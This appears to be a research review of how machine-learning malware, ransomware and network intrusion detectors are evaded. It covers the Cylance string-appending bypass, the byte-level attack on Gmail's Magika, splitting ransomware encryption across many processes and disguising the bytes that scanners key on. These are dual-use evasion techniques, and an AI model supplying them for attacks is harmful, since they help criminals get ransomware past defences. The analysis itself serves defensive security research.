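Adding text typical of benign programs worked by far the best. The text did not have to come from the training files, so an attacker would not need to know what those were. Where the text was added mattered much less. Evasion rates were between 50% and 65% whether it went in or around sections, between the parts that Linux loads into memory, or in existing gaps and at the end of the file. Rewriting the program's instructions without adding any text never succeeded. The network seems to have relied heavily on text and very little on the exact form of the code.

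These results may not hold for a network trained on more data. MalConv has about a million adjustable parameters, and 882 programs are very few to train them on. With so little data, a network may well come to rely on a few telltale strings.

### What an evasion rate can show

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model it targets. In *MERLIN* (2022), the same attack method evaded MalConv with 100% of files, a network that treats the file as a grey-scale picture with 98%, and the EMBER trees with 67%. A different learning method for the attack raised the rate against the EMBER trees to 74%.

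*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) offers the fairest comparison. It trained 30 models on the same files and tested them on altered versions of 5,000 programs, made with up to 500 queries per file. Six of the models, including all four discussed here, were set to a false positive rate of 1%. The robustness score averages the detection rate over increasing amounts of alteration, so 1 means that the model still detected everything. The EMBER trees scored 0.80, MalConv 0.18 and a picture-based network 0.01. All three had an F1 of at least 0.97 on unaltered files, so high accuracy in an ordinary test did not show which models would fail on altered ones.

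Learning from raw bytes doesn't fully explain MalConv's weakness, because another raw-byte network scored 0.79. That network reads only about the first 100 KB of a file, and it may have done better because much of the added material lay beyond that point.

The trees' score of 0.80 is hard to reconcile with GAMMA's earlier success against the same type of model. The two studies used different malware, benign material and trained models, and the *EXE-Bench* score covers several attacks and sizes of change. A rate describes one attack on one trained model, and another model with the same features and learning method may give a different result.

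The highest evasion rates may come from weak targets. The tools in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset* evaded the 2018 EMBER model with 98.4% of the files it had detected in one collection and 92.2% in another. But the model had detected only 42.1% of the first collection before the files were changed. The EMBER2024 model detected 97.6% of that collection, and the tools had relatively little success against it. The 98.4% figure also favors the attacker, since the researchers ran six versions of their tools and kept the best result for each file.

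GAMMA's tree model had a false positive rate of 3.9%, which would mean about 39,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a million files. A vendor would need a much higher threshold for calling a file malicious, which would make evasion easier than the table suggests. The Linux study had no benign files in its final test, so its false positive rate is unknown.

The number of attempts ranges from ten changes per file in the reinforcement-learning study to possibly a few thousand versions in the Linux study. An attacker can realistically make thousands of attempts mainly if he has his own copy of the model.

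Researchers often don't check whether the altered programs still work, which is the most serious gap in this research. Anderson and colleagues ran ten of theirs and two failed, although every change was supposed to leave the program working. Malware often breaks the rules of the file format in ways that Windows tolerates but editing software does not, so taking the file apart and rebuilding it can damage it. Ten files are too few for a reliable estimate. With eight successes, the true share of altered programs that still work could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

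Hrdonka and Jureček left it to later work to test thoroughly whether their modified files still run, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset* does not test whether its files work. It does report that one tool sometimes returned the same output for different input files, over 2,000 times in one collection. The researchers replaced those files but would have missed subtler damage. The share of files that both evade a model and still do harm is therefore probably lower than most published evasion rates.

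This is less of an obstacle for a criminal, who can run the altered program on his own machine and discard it if it fails. A ransomware developer may also have the source code, which would let him rewrite and rebuild the program instead of patching the finished file, as the researchers had to.

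## How did real products and full pipelines hold up against altered files?

A product combines the model with signatures, lists of exceptions and rules about file names, and an attacker has to get past each one that applies to his file. Researchers have described two such attacks on real products in detail, one on Cylance's antivirus software in 2019 and one on Gmail's attachment scanner in 2025. Others have attacked a complete pipeline built for research, or measured how often altered files get past commercial antivirus products.

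### Cylance: one set of strings for almost any file

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, published a way to make the product CylancePROTECT accept malware. They chose it because it relied almost entirely on a learned model, was well regarded and was easy to download. According to their report, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the software turned each program into 7,000 numbers, which a neural network reduced to a score between −1,000 (malicious) and +1,000 (benign). Many of the numbers depended on readable text. The software looked up every string from the file in a large table, and each match raised or lowered some of the numbers.

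The product also had a list of a few dozen program families that it could clear or block regardless of the network's score. One was a popular online game, which the network had probably blocked by mistake. The researchers guessed that Cylance had later retrained the network to accept the game, and that the network now treated the game's text as a sign of harmless software. They added strings from the game to a well-known password-stealing tool, which raised its score from −852 to 999 without changing what the tool did.

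Attackers usually have to search for a suitable change to each program. Against Cylance, the same strings worked on most of the malware the researchers tried, so once they had the strings, making another evasive file took almost no effort. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, one of the two researchers said the analysis, bypass and write-up took about a week. By their own account, neither was an AI expert.

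Estimates of the bypass's success rate differ. Skylight reported success with all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and with 340 of a larger set of 384 files (88.54%). The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a group at Carnegie Mellon University that catalogues software flaws, cites a rate of about 85%, which seems to repeat Skylight's result. Cylance told the group that the bypass had worked on 50% of files in its internal tests.

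Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, so the result for the leading programs adds little to the result for the larger set. The difference between 88.54% and 50% may come from the choice of files, but Cylance did not publish its sample. The CERT Coordination Center thought an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. However, the researchers had run altered programs on machines protected by the product, and nothing else had stopped the programs. Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* reports the researchers' view that the list of exceptions became a serious flaw only because no signatures or hand-written rules checked the model's conclusion.

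Cylance announced a fix three days after the disclosure. It added checks for tampering to the software that extracts the features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In early September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. That month, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported the results of a test by SE Labs, a testing company that BlackBerry Cylance had asked to examine the update. SE Labs had altered common malware using Skylight's technique and others, and the product reportedly caught every variant. The announcement doesn't give the number of files tested. The result is good evidence that the fix stopped the published attack, but weaker evidence that it would stop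 attacks nobody had yet looked for.

The CERT Coordination Center doubted that the patch was a general fix. It expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought that the remaining features almost certainly still allowed tampering. It based this on an analogy with networks that recognise faces or road scenes, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made deception harder. Later attacks on models such as MalConv and the EMBER trees have mostly supported its view. It advised customers to keep other layers of protection, such as a scanner on the mail server.

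### Gmail: fooling the model that chooses the scanner

The Skylight researchers had to extract Cylance's model from the product, whereas Nasr and colleagues could download Magika, the file-type model that Gmail was then using, and calculate which bytes to change.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and assigns the file to one of 113 types. Nasr and colleagues adapted a gradient method designed for attacking language models. The adapted method finds the bytes that most affect the classification, tries replacements and keeps the best one. They tested it on ten files of each type. Changing five bytes per file caused Magika to misidentify 90% of them.

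Some of those changes would have made the files unusable. The researchers therefore repeated the attack on seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and altered only parts that don't affect how the file works, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough for the attack to succeed on 90% of the files, and with more changes it succeeded on all of them.

The 90% figure is how often Magika got the file type wrong, not how often malware reached an inbox. The test files were chosen at random from Magika's own test data rather than from a malware collection, and probably only about 70 of them were in the seven formats.

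For the complete pipeline, Nasr and colleagues describe a single demonstration, which they carried out with Gmail's permission. Gmail's other checks forced several conditions on them:

- Gmail seemed to send any file with a PDF extension straight to the PDF scanner, so the file could not have that extension.
- The signature check comes before Magika, so they chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed.
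- An older kind of file-type detector, based on fixed rules, also had to misidentify the file.

Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account that the researchers controlled. The file opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux that can choose a program based on a file's contents. On a system that relies on the file extension, the attacker would have to persuade the victim to restore the extension.

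One file got through, which proves that a route existed but isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Simple file-extension rules limited the attack more than the neural network did.

### Why retraining was not enough, and what Google did instead

The simplest remedy was to retrain Magika and keep the new version private. Training begins with random numbers, so retraining produces different parameters. An attacker who had only one substitute model could fool the private model 35% of the time by changing ten bytes, compared with at least 90% for an attacker who had the model itself.

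But an attacker can train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them. As Nasr and colleagues added substitutes, the success rate approached that of a direct attack. The attack took more work when the private model had a different architecture from the substitutes or read different parts of the file. With enough substitutes, though, it still succeeded more than 90% of the time against a model that read different parts.

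Adversarial training, which means including altered files in the training data with their correct labels, protected the model against changes of the size it had been trained on, but larger changes still succeeded nearly every time. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training included ten-byte changes, and to below 90% with 15-byte changes.

The defence that Google deployed scrambles the model's input with a secret key. The software divides the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten rounds, to each block. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled blocks. An attacker can still change any byte, but can't calculate what the model will receive without the key, and substitute models trained with other keys poorly predict how the real one will behave. More rounds would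 hide more from the attacker but also from the model, whose accuracy dropped as rounds were added. One round takes less than a microsecond per file.

Nasr and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models, each with its own key. The attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

This is a large improvement, mainly because attacks succeed less often. Most common formats leave more than 1,000 changeable bytes near the start of the file, so changing 50 is no harder than changing 13. Even at a 20% success rate, an attacker who sent five different versions would have a 67% chance of getting at least one misidentified, if the attempts were independent. They may not be, since a file that fails once may keep failing, and Google can observe each attempt.

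Changing many bytes at random can also confuse the defended model. The defence doesn't protect against someone who steals the key, and an attacker who can query the deployed model at length does better than one who relies on substitute models. The defence is still useful because it lets Google publish a version of Magika without giving attackers much help against the version in Gmail.

### OBELISK: speed against robustness

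Outsiders can't see which level of Gmail's pipeline stopped an attack, but they can with OBELISK, the research pipeline made up of signatures, a static model and a behaviour model. Ponte and colleagues built 37 versions of it. In the standard version, the static model can block a file but cannot clear it. The other 36 apply the two-threshold rule, under which the static model also clears any file that scores δ or less. They combine 12 values of δ with three ways of training the models.

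| Version | Static model trained on | Behaviour model trained on | Robustness to altered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | all 100,212 files | all 67,611 reports | best in almost every test |
| Early clearance | the same | the same | next best, at middle values of δ |
| Early clearance, less data for the static model | 79,319 files that the signature level had not decided | the same | next best, at middle values of δ |
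| Early clearance, less data for both models | the same 79,319 files | 3,373 to 59,461 reports, depending on δ | worst |

If nobody altered the files, the version of OBELISK that was quickest to train would be an easy choice. With the smallest training set for the behaviour model, it still detected about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The versions that trained the behaviour model on every report needed at least 100 hours of preparation and training, mostly because of the emulator.

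Ponte and colleagues tested robustness by altering 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven kinds of malware, including ransomware. They added bytes at the end or inserted content from benign programs with GAMMA, the genetic search described earlier. Each of their four attackers prepared files against the parts of the pipeline he knew, using a public model if he did not have the static model. The researchers then ran the altered files through the complete pipelines. They counted an attack as successful if any altered version of a file got through, so the results apply to an attacker who always picks the best method for each file.

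The standard version was by far the slowest, but also the most robust against almost all the attackers. With the widest benign zone and the least training data, fooling the static model was often enough to defeat the whole pipeline. The narrowest zone was not the safest, however, as the early-clearance versions were most robust with δ at roughly 0.003 to 0.005.

In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks aimed at the learned model when the attackers did not know the rules, and about 25% when they knew the rules and avoided content that triggered them. These were ordinary public signatures, the oldest and cheapest part of the pipeline.

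Part of the explanation is that attacks on a model leave traces. In the earlier SLIFER experiments, Ponte and colleagues found that signatures often blocked files with inserted content because the insertion had created recognisable byte patterns. But some signatures apply only to files below a certain size, and attacks that enlarged a file past that limit avoided them.

The behaviour model added little. It stopped some attacks when trained on all the reports, but when trained on 3,373 reports, it stopped almost none of the files that had passed the first two levels. Since the alterations don't affect a program's behaviour, the model probably missed these files because it wasn't accurate enough, not because the attacker had fooled it.

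Attacks also slowed the pipeline, even when they failed. Altered files are larger, so extracting their features takes longer, and those the static model can't classify with confidence go on to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could deliberately overload a pipeline this way.

The results for training on less data seem to contradict the group's earlier work. In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) reported that training a model only on files that signatures had not flagged made the system more robust to altered files and to drift. However, the system's false alarms could not be reduced below a certain number, because changing the model's threshold does not remove those caused by bad signatures. They compared this system with models trained on all the data, so the signatures themselves may have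 provided some of the improvement. In the OBELISK tests, every version had signatures, and training on less data did not help.

OBELISK's figures are probably too favourable to the defender, for at least two reasons. The attackers only made changes aimed at static analysis and never adapted their files to the full pipeline's verdicts. The malware also dated from 2022, while the signatures came from public collections downloaded in April 2025, so analysts had had three years to write rules for it. They would not have that time with new ransomware. However, a vendor has far more signatures than the 236 in OBELISK and can keep some secret.

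### When another layer helps

Whether a layer makes evasion harder depends largely on whether it can clear a file as well as block it. Suppose, with invented figures, that signatures miss half of a set of altered files. Of the files they miss, the static model blocks 20%, gives 40% a confidently benign score and is unsure about the other 40%. The behaviour model misses 30% of the files it receives. If the static model can only block, the behaviour model examines everything that is left, and the share of files that get through is

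0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 12%.

If the static model can also clear files, those with a confidently benign score escape at once, and the share becomes

0.5 × (0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 26%.

With the same layers, clearing a file before all of them have checked it more than doubles the attacker's success. Magika can do similar damage by sending a file to the wrong scanner. In Skylight's tests of Cylance, a benign score from the neural network was effectively the final decision.

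Multiplying the rates also assumes that the layers make unrelated mistakes. An attacker looks for changes that get past several layers at once, as OBELISK's best-informed attacker did with the signatures and the static model. The layers together may then be only slightly harder to evade than the strongest layer alone.

Layers that can only block files also have a drawback, because their false alarms add up. Three layers that each wrongly flag 0.1% of benign files could together flag up to 0.3%. In a million files, nearly all of them benign, that is up to about 3,000 false alarms, compared with about 1,000 from a single layer. Vendors therefore have a reason besides speed to let some layers clear files.

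### How often altered files beat commercial antivirus

Several teams have tested commercial antivirus products, with very different results. In *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*, Kozák and Jureček (2023) altered 2,000 malicious files with five research tools and submitted them to nine of the best-rated products on VirusTotal. When the first tool failed to get a file past a product, they ran the altered file through a second tool. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the static scanners of 11 products, ten commercial and one open-source, on their own computers.

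| Alteration | Average evasion rate | Most resistant product | Least resistant product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozák and Jureček: best single tool | 11.7% | 2.2% | 34.5% |
| Kozák and Jureček: best pair of tools | 15.9% | at most 3.5% | 44.8% |
| Yang and colleagues: GAMMA | 9.4% | 1.8% | 35.6% |
| Yang and colleagues: another general method | 20.9% | 5.3% | 55.2% |
| Yang and colleagues: disguising the bytes that trigger detection | 83.8% | 75.0% | 92.5% |

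The first four rates are much lower than those against individual models, partly because these were transfer attacks. Kozák and Jureček prepared their files against MalConv and the EMBER trees, not the products. Their best single tool made random changes and did better than a version of the same tool that had learned which changes worked on the EMBER trees, so that learning apparently helped little against the products.

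*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* found the same gap. Most of the ten leading products it tested on VirusTotal resisted the altered files that had fooled the 2018 EMBER model, but some of the less prominent scanners missed many of them. The least resistant product in these tests was often ten or more times as easy to evade as the most resistant, so a buyer cannot infer much about one product from an average.

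The 83.8% needs a different explanation. For each product, Yang and colleagues worked out which bytes its verdict depended on and trained a model to predict them in new files. For 93% of the files, they found fewer than 20 such bytes. Disguising the predicted regions usually got the file past the scanner. Adding harmless material, which left those regions intact, usually failed. Copying the regions into benign programs made nine of the 11 products raise false alarms, in 81% of attempts on average.

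This suggests that static scanning in these products still depends heavily on signatures or similar rules. The open-source scanner's signatures are public, which allowed a check that supports this reading. When Yang and colleagues could locate the matching signature in a file, it overlapped 97% of the time with the critical bytes they had found. The evidence is less direct for the commercial products. Changing a few bytes can also change a learned model's verdict, as it did with Magika, so a small number of critical bytes does not prove that a signature was responsible.

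Most of the research tools were designed to fool models, and they may have failed because a signature still matched. If so, the low rates in the table are weak evidence of how robust the products' learned models are. An attacker who removes the match faces the scanner's other defenses, which stopped only about one file in six in these tests.

Finding the critical bytes took about 67 scans and two seconds per file on average, and the products set no limit on the number of scans. When the researchers retested altered files on updated versions of seven products seven months later, the evasion rate had fallen by only about seven percentage points.

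The 83.8% is probably higher than an attacker would achieve with malware in general, because Yang and colleagues focused on files with few critical bytes and none larger than 1 MB. They tested a sample of 48 altered files and found that 92% still worked. Kozák and Jureček did not check whether their altered files worked, so some of those counted in the 15.9% may have been broken.

At least one tool has done far better than the others without locating the critical bytes. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* cites tests by the tool's developers in which 93% of files evaded one unnamed commercial product and 99% evaded another, compared with 17% and 15% for GAMMA. In the paper's own tests, the leading products mostly resisted the tool, but these tests used a free packer in place of its commercial one and aimed it at the EMBER models instead of the products. Either change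 could explain the difference.

Nearly all these tests, like any on VirusTotal, covered only part of what a customer buys. Yang and colleagues tested neither cloud analysis nor behaviour monitoring. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) did test AI agents against seven endpoint products in operation. The agents evaded them in 20% to 88% of runs at first and in 19% to 83% a month later. A program with disguised bytes has to restore them before it can use them, so software that watches it run may still detect what the scanner missed.

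## Are detectors that watch behaviour or network traffic harder to evade?

Adding harmless text to a file does not fool a detector that records what the program does. The attacker has to change the program's actions. To evade a network detector, he has to change his traffic and still achieve his goal. Both are harder than adding text to a file, but researchers have completely evaded three behavioural ransomware detectors, one of them commercial. Network detectors seem harder to evade, partly because few researchers have tried attacks that a real intruder could carry out.

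### What ransomware does to files

Ransomware has to find the victim's files, read them and replace their contents before anyone intervenes. De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2019), in *The Naked Sun*, listed the signs that detectors look for:

- the program lists many folders and opens nearly every file in them
- it reads and writes far more files than most programs do, in quick succession
- it handles unrelated types of file, whereas a PDF reader mostly opens PDFs
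- it overwrites whole files, so the new contents have nothing in common with the old
- the data it writes looks random

Ransomware often also deletes the backup copies that Windows keeps on the same computer, which few ordinary programs have reason to do.

Detectors usually measure randomness as entropy. If pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Shannon entropy, H, reaches its maximum of 8 bits per byte when all 256 byte values are equally common, as they nearly are in a large encrypted file. In De Gaspari and colleagues' recordings, entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1 averaged 0.88 for the data that ransomware wrote and 0.48 for the data that benign programs wrote.

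None of these signs alone proves that a program is ransomware, because backup software also reads every file and compression software also writes data that looks random. Detectors therefore rely on combinations of signs. All 383 ransomware programs in the recordings listed folders and read, wrote and renamed files, but only about 19% of the benign processes did all four.

Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026), in *SA-DRL*, give the usual argument for detectors that watch behaviour: however criminals disguise the file, the ransomware must eventually do something a detector can observe. They trained their own detector to treat a missed attack as four times as bad as a false alarm, and it missed 0.8% of the ransomware in a set of 2,000 programs. Their figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 0.9% of the harmless programs. However, they kept only ransomware that at least 45 antivirus products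 already recognised, and nobody had altered it to evade their model. The test therefore shows that ordinary ransomware behaves distinctively, but not whether attackers could change that behaviour to avoid detection.

The argument has a gap. An attack as a whole must perform all these actions, but no single process has to.

### Dividing the work

Most of the detectors that De Gaspari and colleagues reviewed evaluate each process separately. A program can start many processes, so an attacker can split the work of encrypting the victim's files among them until each one looks harmless.

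De Gaspari and colleagues tested how hard it is to evade two research detectors, both built from sets of decision trees. ShieldFS classifies a process up to 28 times, first when the process has opened 0.1% of the computer's files and last when it has opened all of them. It raises an alarm if it classifies the process as malicious three times in a row. RWGuard classifies the last three seconds of activity and, if that activity is suspicious, also checks the changed files.

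The simplest attack splits the files among several processes. It reduced ShieldFS's accuracy from 98.6% to 65.5% with two processes and to 20.1% with ten. These figures overstate the attack's success because they count verdicts on individual processes. A detector that flags only two of ten processes still raises an alarm, although the other eight may finish their files first. To avoid detection entirely, the attacker needed about 11,000 processes, a number that would itself be conspicuous.

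Two refinements needed far fewer processes. In one, each process performs only one kind of operation, such as reading or renaming. In the other, each process copies the mix and amount of activity typical of ordinary programs.

| How the attacker divides the work | Processes needed to evade ShieldFS completely | Processes needed to evade RWGuard completely |
|---|---|---|
| Each process handles a share of the files | about 11,000 | 400 |
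| Each process performs one kind of operation | 20 | 64 |
| Each process imitates ordinary programs | 170 | 10 |

The second method works because the ransomware in the training data always combined the same operations, so a process that only renames files looks nothing like it. The models had learned how existing ransomware organises its operations, which its developers can change.

The figures in the table come from recordings of 42 real ransomware programs. De Gaspari and colleagues cut the recordings into pieces and fed them to the detectors. They also built a working prototype and ran it on a virtual machine with 33,625 files. With 18 processes, it encrypted every file without triggering an alarm from ShieldFS, RWGuard or a leading commercial product whose workings the researchers did not know.

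Both research detectors had further checks that might have helped, but these never ran because the first model confidently classified the attack as benign, as can happen in a pipeline that clears files early. ShieldFS has a model that evaluates all processes together, but uses it only when the result for a single process is unclear. RWGuard examines changed files only after its behaviour model has flagged suspicious activity.

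The experiment left out one of RWGuard's defences, decoy files. These are fake documents that no legitimate program has reason to change, so changing one exposes a process as malicious even if it does little else. De Gaspari and colleagues call decoys promising but say that they raise usability concerns and that researchers have hardly studied how to evade them. The commercial result also covers only one version of one product, from 2019 or earlier.

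A more direct remedy is to judge cooperating processes as a group, but the detector must first identify which processes belong together, and they can communicate in many ways, some hidden. De Gaspari and colleagues doubted that a more sophisticated model would help if it used the same features, because the attack makes those features look exactly like ordinary activity.

They describe the attack as fairly easy to implement. A ransomware developer would need to build it only once for all affiliates, so the cost per victim, C/n, would be tiny. Yet in the multi-process ransomware they knew of, a single process still did all the encryption, perhaps because criminals had not needed anything better.

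### Measuring the whole machine

Another way to counter divided work is to measure the whole computer instead of individual processes. Hirano and Kobayashi (2025), in *Evasive Ransomware Attacks Using Low-level Behavioral Adversarial Examples*, tested a neural network that does this with data from a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system. The hypervisor records how much data the machine reads and writes, how random that data is, and which parts of the disk and memory the machine uses. Splitting the work among processes should not hide much from such a detector, though Hirano and Kobayashi did not test that.

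Instead they modified the leaked source code of the well-known ransomware program Conti. They made 24 versions that differed in how many files they worked on at once, how much of each file they encrypted, and how long they paused between files. The detection rate ranged from 98% for the versions that were easiest to detect to 64% for the hardest, with an average of 88%, calculated from their results. Slowing the program down did not help it evade detection. The detector caught about 95% of runs with the longest pause and 78% of runs with none.

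The fall from 98% to 64% is weaker evidence of evasion than it seems, because both figures are for modified versions. The 64% is also the lowest of 24 results, so it is probably partly due to chance. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 verdicts per version. With so few, the true rate for the hardest version could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%.

Hirano and Kobayashi concluded that their changes were not enough for reliable evasion. An affiliate usually encrypts many machines at once, and a 36% chance of escaping detection on each would leave almost no chance of escaping on all of ten machines if the chances were independent. They may not be, because the same program would tend to get the same verdict on similar computers. The attackers in this study could also vary only three settings on one type of computer, while a developer willing to rewrite the program could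 try much more.

### Encrypting only part of each file

Criminals already weaken the signs of ransomware by encrypting only scattered pieces of a file. This takes less time than encrypting the whole file, and it can make a document useless even if most of its bytes are intact. *Rhea* (Kim, Hong and Mannan, 2026) lists Black Basta, BlackCat, Play and LockBit as families that do this.

Randomness is a poor sign of ransomware that encrypts only parts of a file. A few encrypted pieces barely change the entropy of the whole file, so a detector would have to measure small pieces separately. But a 64-byte piece contains at most 64 different values, so its entropy cannot exceed log₂ 64 = 6 bits per byte, compared with 8 for a large encrypted file. A threshold low enough to catch such pieces would also flag ordinary documents, because most Word documents and many PDFs consist largely of compressed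 data, which has nearly the same entropy as encrypted data.

Kim and colleagues' system, Rhea, checks whether a file still follows the rules of its format. It works on virtual machines in four steps.

1. At scheduled times, for instance every night, software outside the virtual machine copies the changed parts of its disk to a server.
2. A statistical test picks out changes that look random. This test is deliberately oversensitive, and in one experiment it flagged about half of the harmless blocks of data.
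3. Rhea works out which files those blocks belong to.
4. It checks the files. Text must consist of valid characters, for example, and a Word document must unpack into properly formed parts.

Rhea's last step, a format check, can detect very small changes. In plain English text, a random byte has a one-in-two chance of being valid, so a file with 20 separately encrypted bytes has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. When Kim and colleagues encrypted single bytes scattered through 1,303 files, the check caught every PDF, Word document and ZIP archive, and 95% of the text files. The text files it missed were presumably short ones in which every altered byte happened to be valid.

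They then ran 78 real ransomware programs, and the format check identified every file these had encrypted. With a sample of this size, the true success rate could still be as low as 96%. The programs encrypted only text files, a simple format to check, and 25 of the 78 belonged to a single family, Babuk. The researchers also copied the encrypted files out and checked them directly, so this test did not cover the first three steps.

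There is less evidence about false alarms. The test of the complete system included only 12 untouched files, whereas a company's staff may change thousands in a day. Rhea cannot judge photographs, music or video by their format, so it compares them with a list of trusted published files, which would not include a photo that an employee took that morning.

Kim and colleagues describe ways to evade their own system. PDF and ZIP files may contain areas that the format barely restricts, where an attacker could put encrypted data without breaking the format's rules. An attacker could also encode encrypted data to look like text. They suggest requiring stricter file formats and decoding suspicious text, but did not test either defence.

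Rhea's main advantage is that it runs outside the Windows virtual machine. An intruder with full control of Windows can disable security software there, but would have to break out of the virtual machine to reach Rhea. The drawback is that a nightly check finds the damage only after it has happened.

### How many files are lost before the alarm

A correct verdict can come too late for many of the files. If ransomware encrypts r files a second and the detector needs d seconds to recognise it, the victim loses about

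L = r × d

files. At an invented rate of 50 files a second, a delay of 30 seconds costs 1,500 files and a delay of five seconds costs 250.

Studies of detectors usually report accuracy and seldom report L, but a rough estimate is possible for ShieldFS. On De Gaspari and colleagues' test machine, its first verdict on an ordinary ransomware process would come after about 34 files. The third, which is needed for an alarm, would come after about 56 if the checkpoints are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Against the divided ransomware, ShieldFS lost all 33,625 files. Hirano and Kobayashi's detector needs 30 seconds of activity, and Rhea may allow the ransomware a whole day.

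Pan, Shu and Alemayoh (2025), in *Towards Low-Latency and Adaptive Ransomware Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, tried to shorten the delay by penalising it during training. Their model reads records of a program's activity that the processor collects. For each pair of harmful and harmless programs, training adds a penalty of t/T, where t is the time at which the model first tells them clearly apart and T is the length of the recording. Their detector responded up to six times faster than earlier ones. In the example, a sixfold speed-up would cut the loss from 1,500 files to 250.

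Some files will still be lost, so Pan and colleagues combine detection with restoring the damaged files, as ShieldFS does. Rhea keeps old copies on its server for the same purpose. If restoration is reliable, a detector that takes a minute may be good enough. Restoring files does nothing about stolen data, though, and a defender needs to look at the network to notice the theft.

### What a network detector measures

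Computers send data in small units called packets. Many learned intrusion detection systems group these into flows, where a flow is the packets two machines exchange over one connection. Typical features are the flow's duration, the number of packets and bytes sent each way, and the time between packets.

A supervised model learns from labelled flows, while an anomaly model learns only from normal traffic. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) preferred anomaly models in *Kitsune* because labelling is expensive, new attacks keep appearing, and normal traffic differs between networks. The drawback, which Sommer and Paxson warned about, is that anomaly models flag a large number of harmless oddities.

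Kitsune, a network traffic detector, caught less than a simple packet count in Arp and colleagues' test. It calculates 23 statistics about the sizes, numbers and timing of recent packets over each of five periods, from a tenth of a second to a minute, which gives it 115 features. Older packets gradually count for less, with a packet's weight halving every 0.2 seconds in the shortest period and every 100 seconds in the longest.

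The features go to a set of autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Because the middle layer cannot hold everything, the network has to learn how the features normally relate to each other, and it reproduces unfamiliar combinations badly. If x is the input, y the reproduction and n the number of features, the error is

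RMSE = √( Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n ).

Suppose an autoencoder has learned that the number of packets and the number of bytes rise and fall together. For ordinary traffic, with scaled values of 0.55 and 0.45, it might return 0.5 and 0.5, an error of 0.05. For a flood of tiny packets, with values of 0.9 and 0.1, it might also return 0.5 and 0.5, an error of 0.4. Kitsune gives each small group of related features its own autoencoder, and a final autoencoder combines their errors into a single score. In the simplest setting, Kitsune raises an alarm when the score exceeds the highest one seen in training.

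Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune mainly on a network of eight surveillance cameras, training it on the first million packets of each recording, or between 8 and 33 minutes of traffic. Half an hour may be enough to learn what is normal for cameras that stream video all day, but office traffic is different at night, at weekends and at the end of the month. The training traffic also has to be free of attacks, because Kitsune treats everything in it as normal.

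Kitsune does not read packet contents, so it can monitor encrypted traffic, which now makes up most internet traffic. Encryption hides the commands an intruder sends and the documents he steals, so a signature that looks for particular contents cannot match them unless the company decrypts the traffic first. An observer can still see which machines are communicating, when, how often and how much they send. In one of Mirsky and colleagues' attacks, an eavesdropping device on a cable slightly delayed the video packets without necessarily changing their contents, and Kitsune could use this kind of timing evidence.

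This evidence is ambiguous, however, because a transfer of fifty gigabytes of stolen files looks much like a fifty-gigabyte backup unless its destination or timing is unusual.

### Why an attacker cannot choose the numbers

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) reports that altered benchmark data fooled 11 models and a combination of several. Such results are common, but they don't necessarily mean that an intruder could do the same, because in most of this research the attacker edits the list of features directly. A real intruder controls only some of the packets from which the detector calculates those features.

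elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a paper first posted in 2023, set out the obstacles in detail. Some features have only a few possible values, such as the number that identifies the protocol. Others describe the victim's replies, over which the attacker has little control. Many depend on each other. If a flow has n packets with an average gap of g seconds, it lasts

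D = (n − 1) × g

seconds. A flow of 11 packets with gaps of 0.1 seconds lasts one second. To make it last two seconds with gaps half as long, the attacker has to send 41 packets, which changes the packet count and probably the number of bytes.

The altered traffic also has to work. The receiving machine discards packets with faulty headers, and changing the contents may remove the command that carries out the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy found that researchers often do not check whether altered traffic still works. Research on altered files has the same gap.

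The attacker's greatest difficulty may be that he can't tell whether he has been detected. He can test a file against an antivirus product as often as he likes, but an intrusion detection system sends alerts only to the company's security staff. Buying a copy of the product helps less than it does with antivirus software, because companies set up these systems differently. A model such as Kitsune learns from each customer's own traffic, so no two customers have the same one.

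### How practical evasion is

elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that there is a wide gap between published attacks and what an intruder could do. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, had already warned that the sheer number of papers on such attacks could mislead defenders into thinking that learned network detectors are unreliable.

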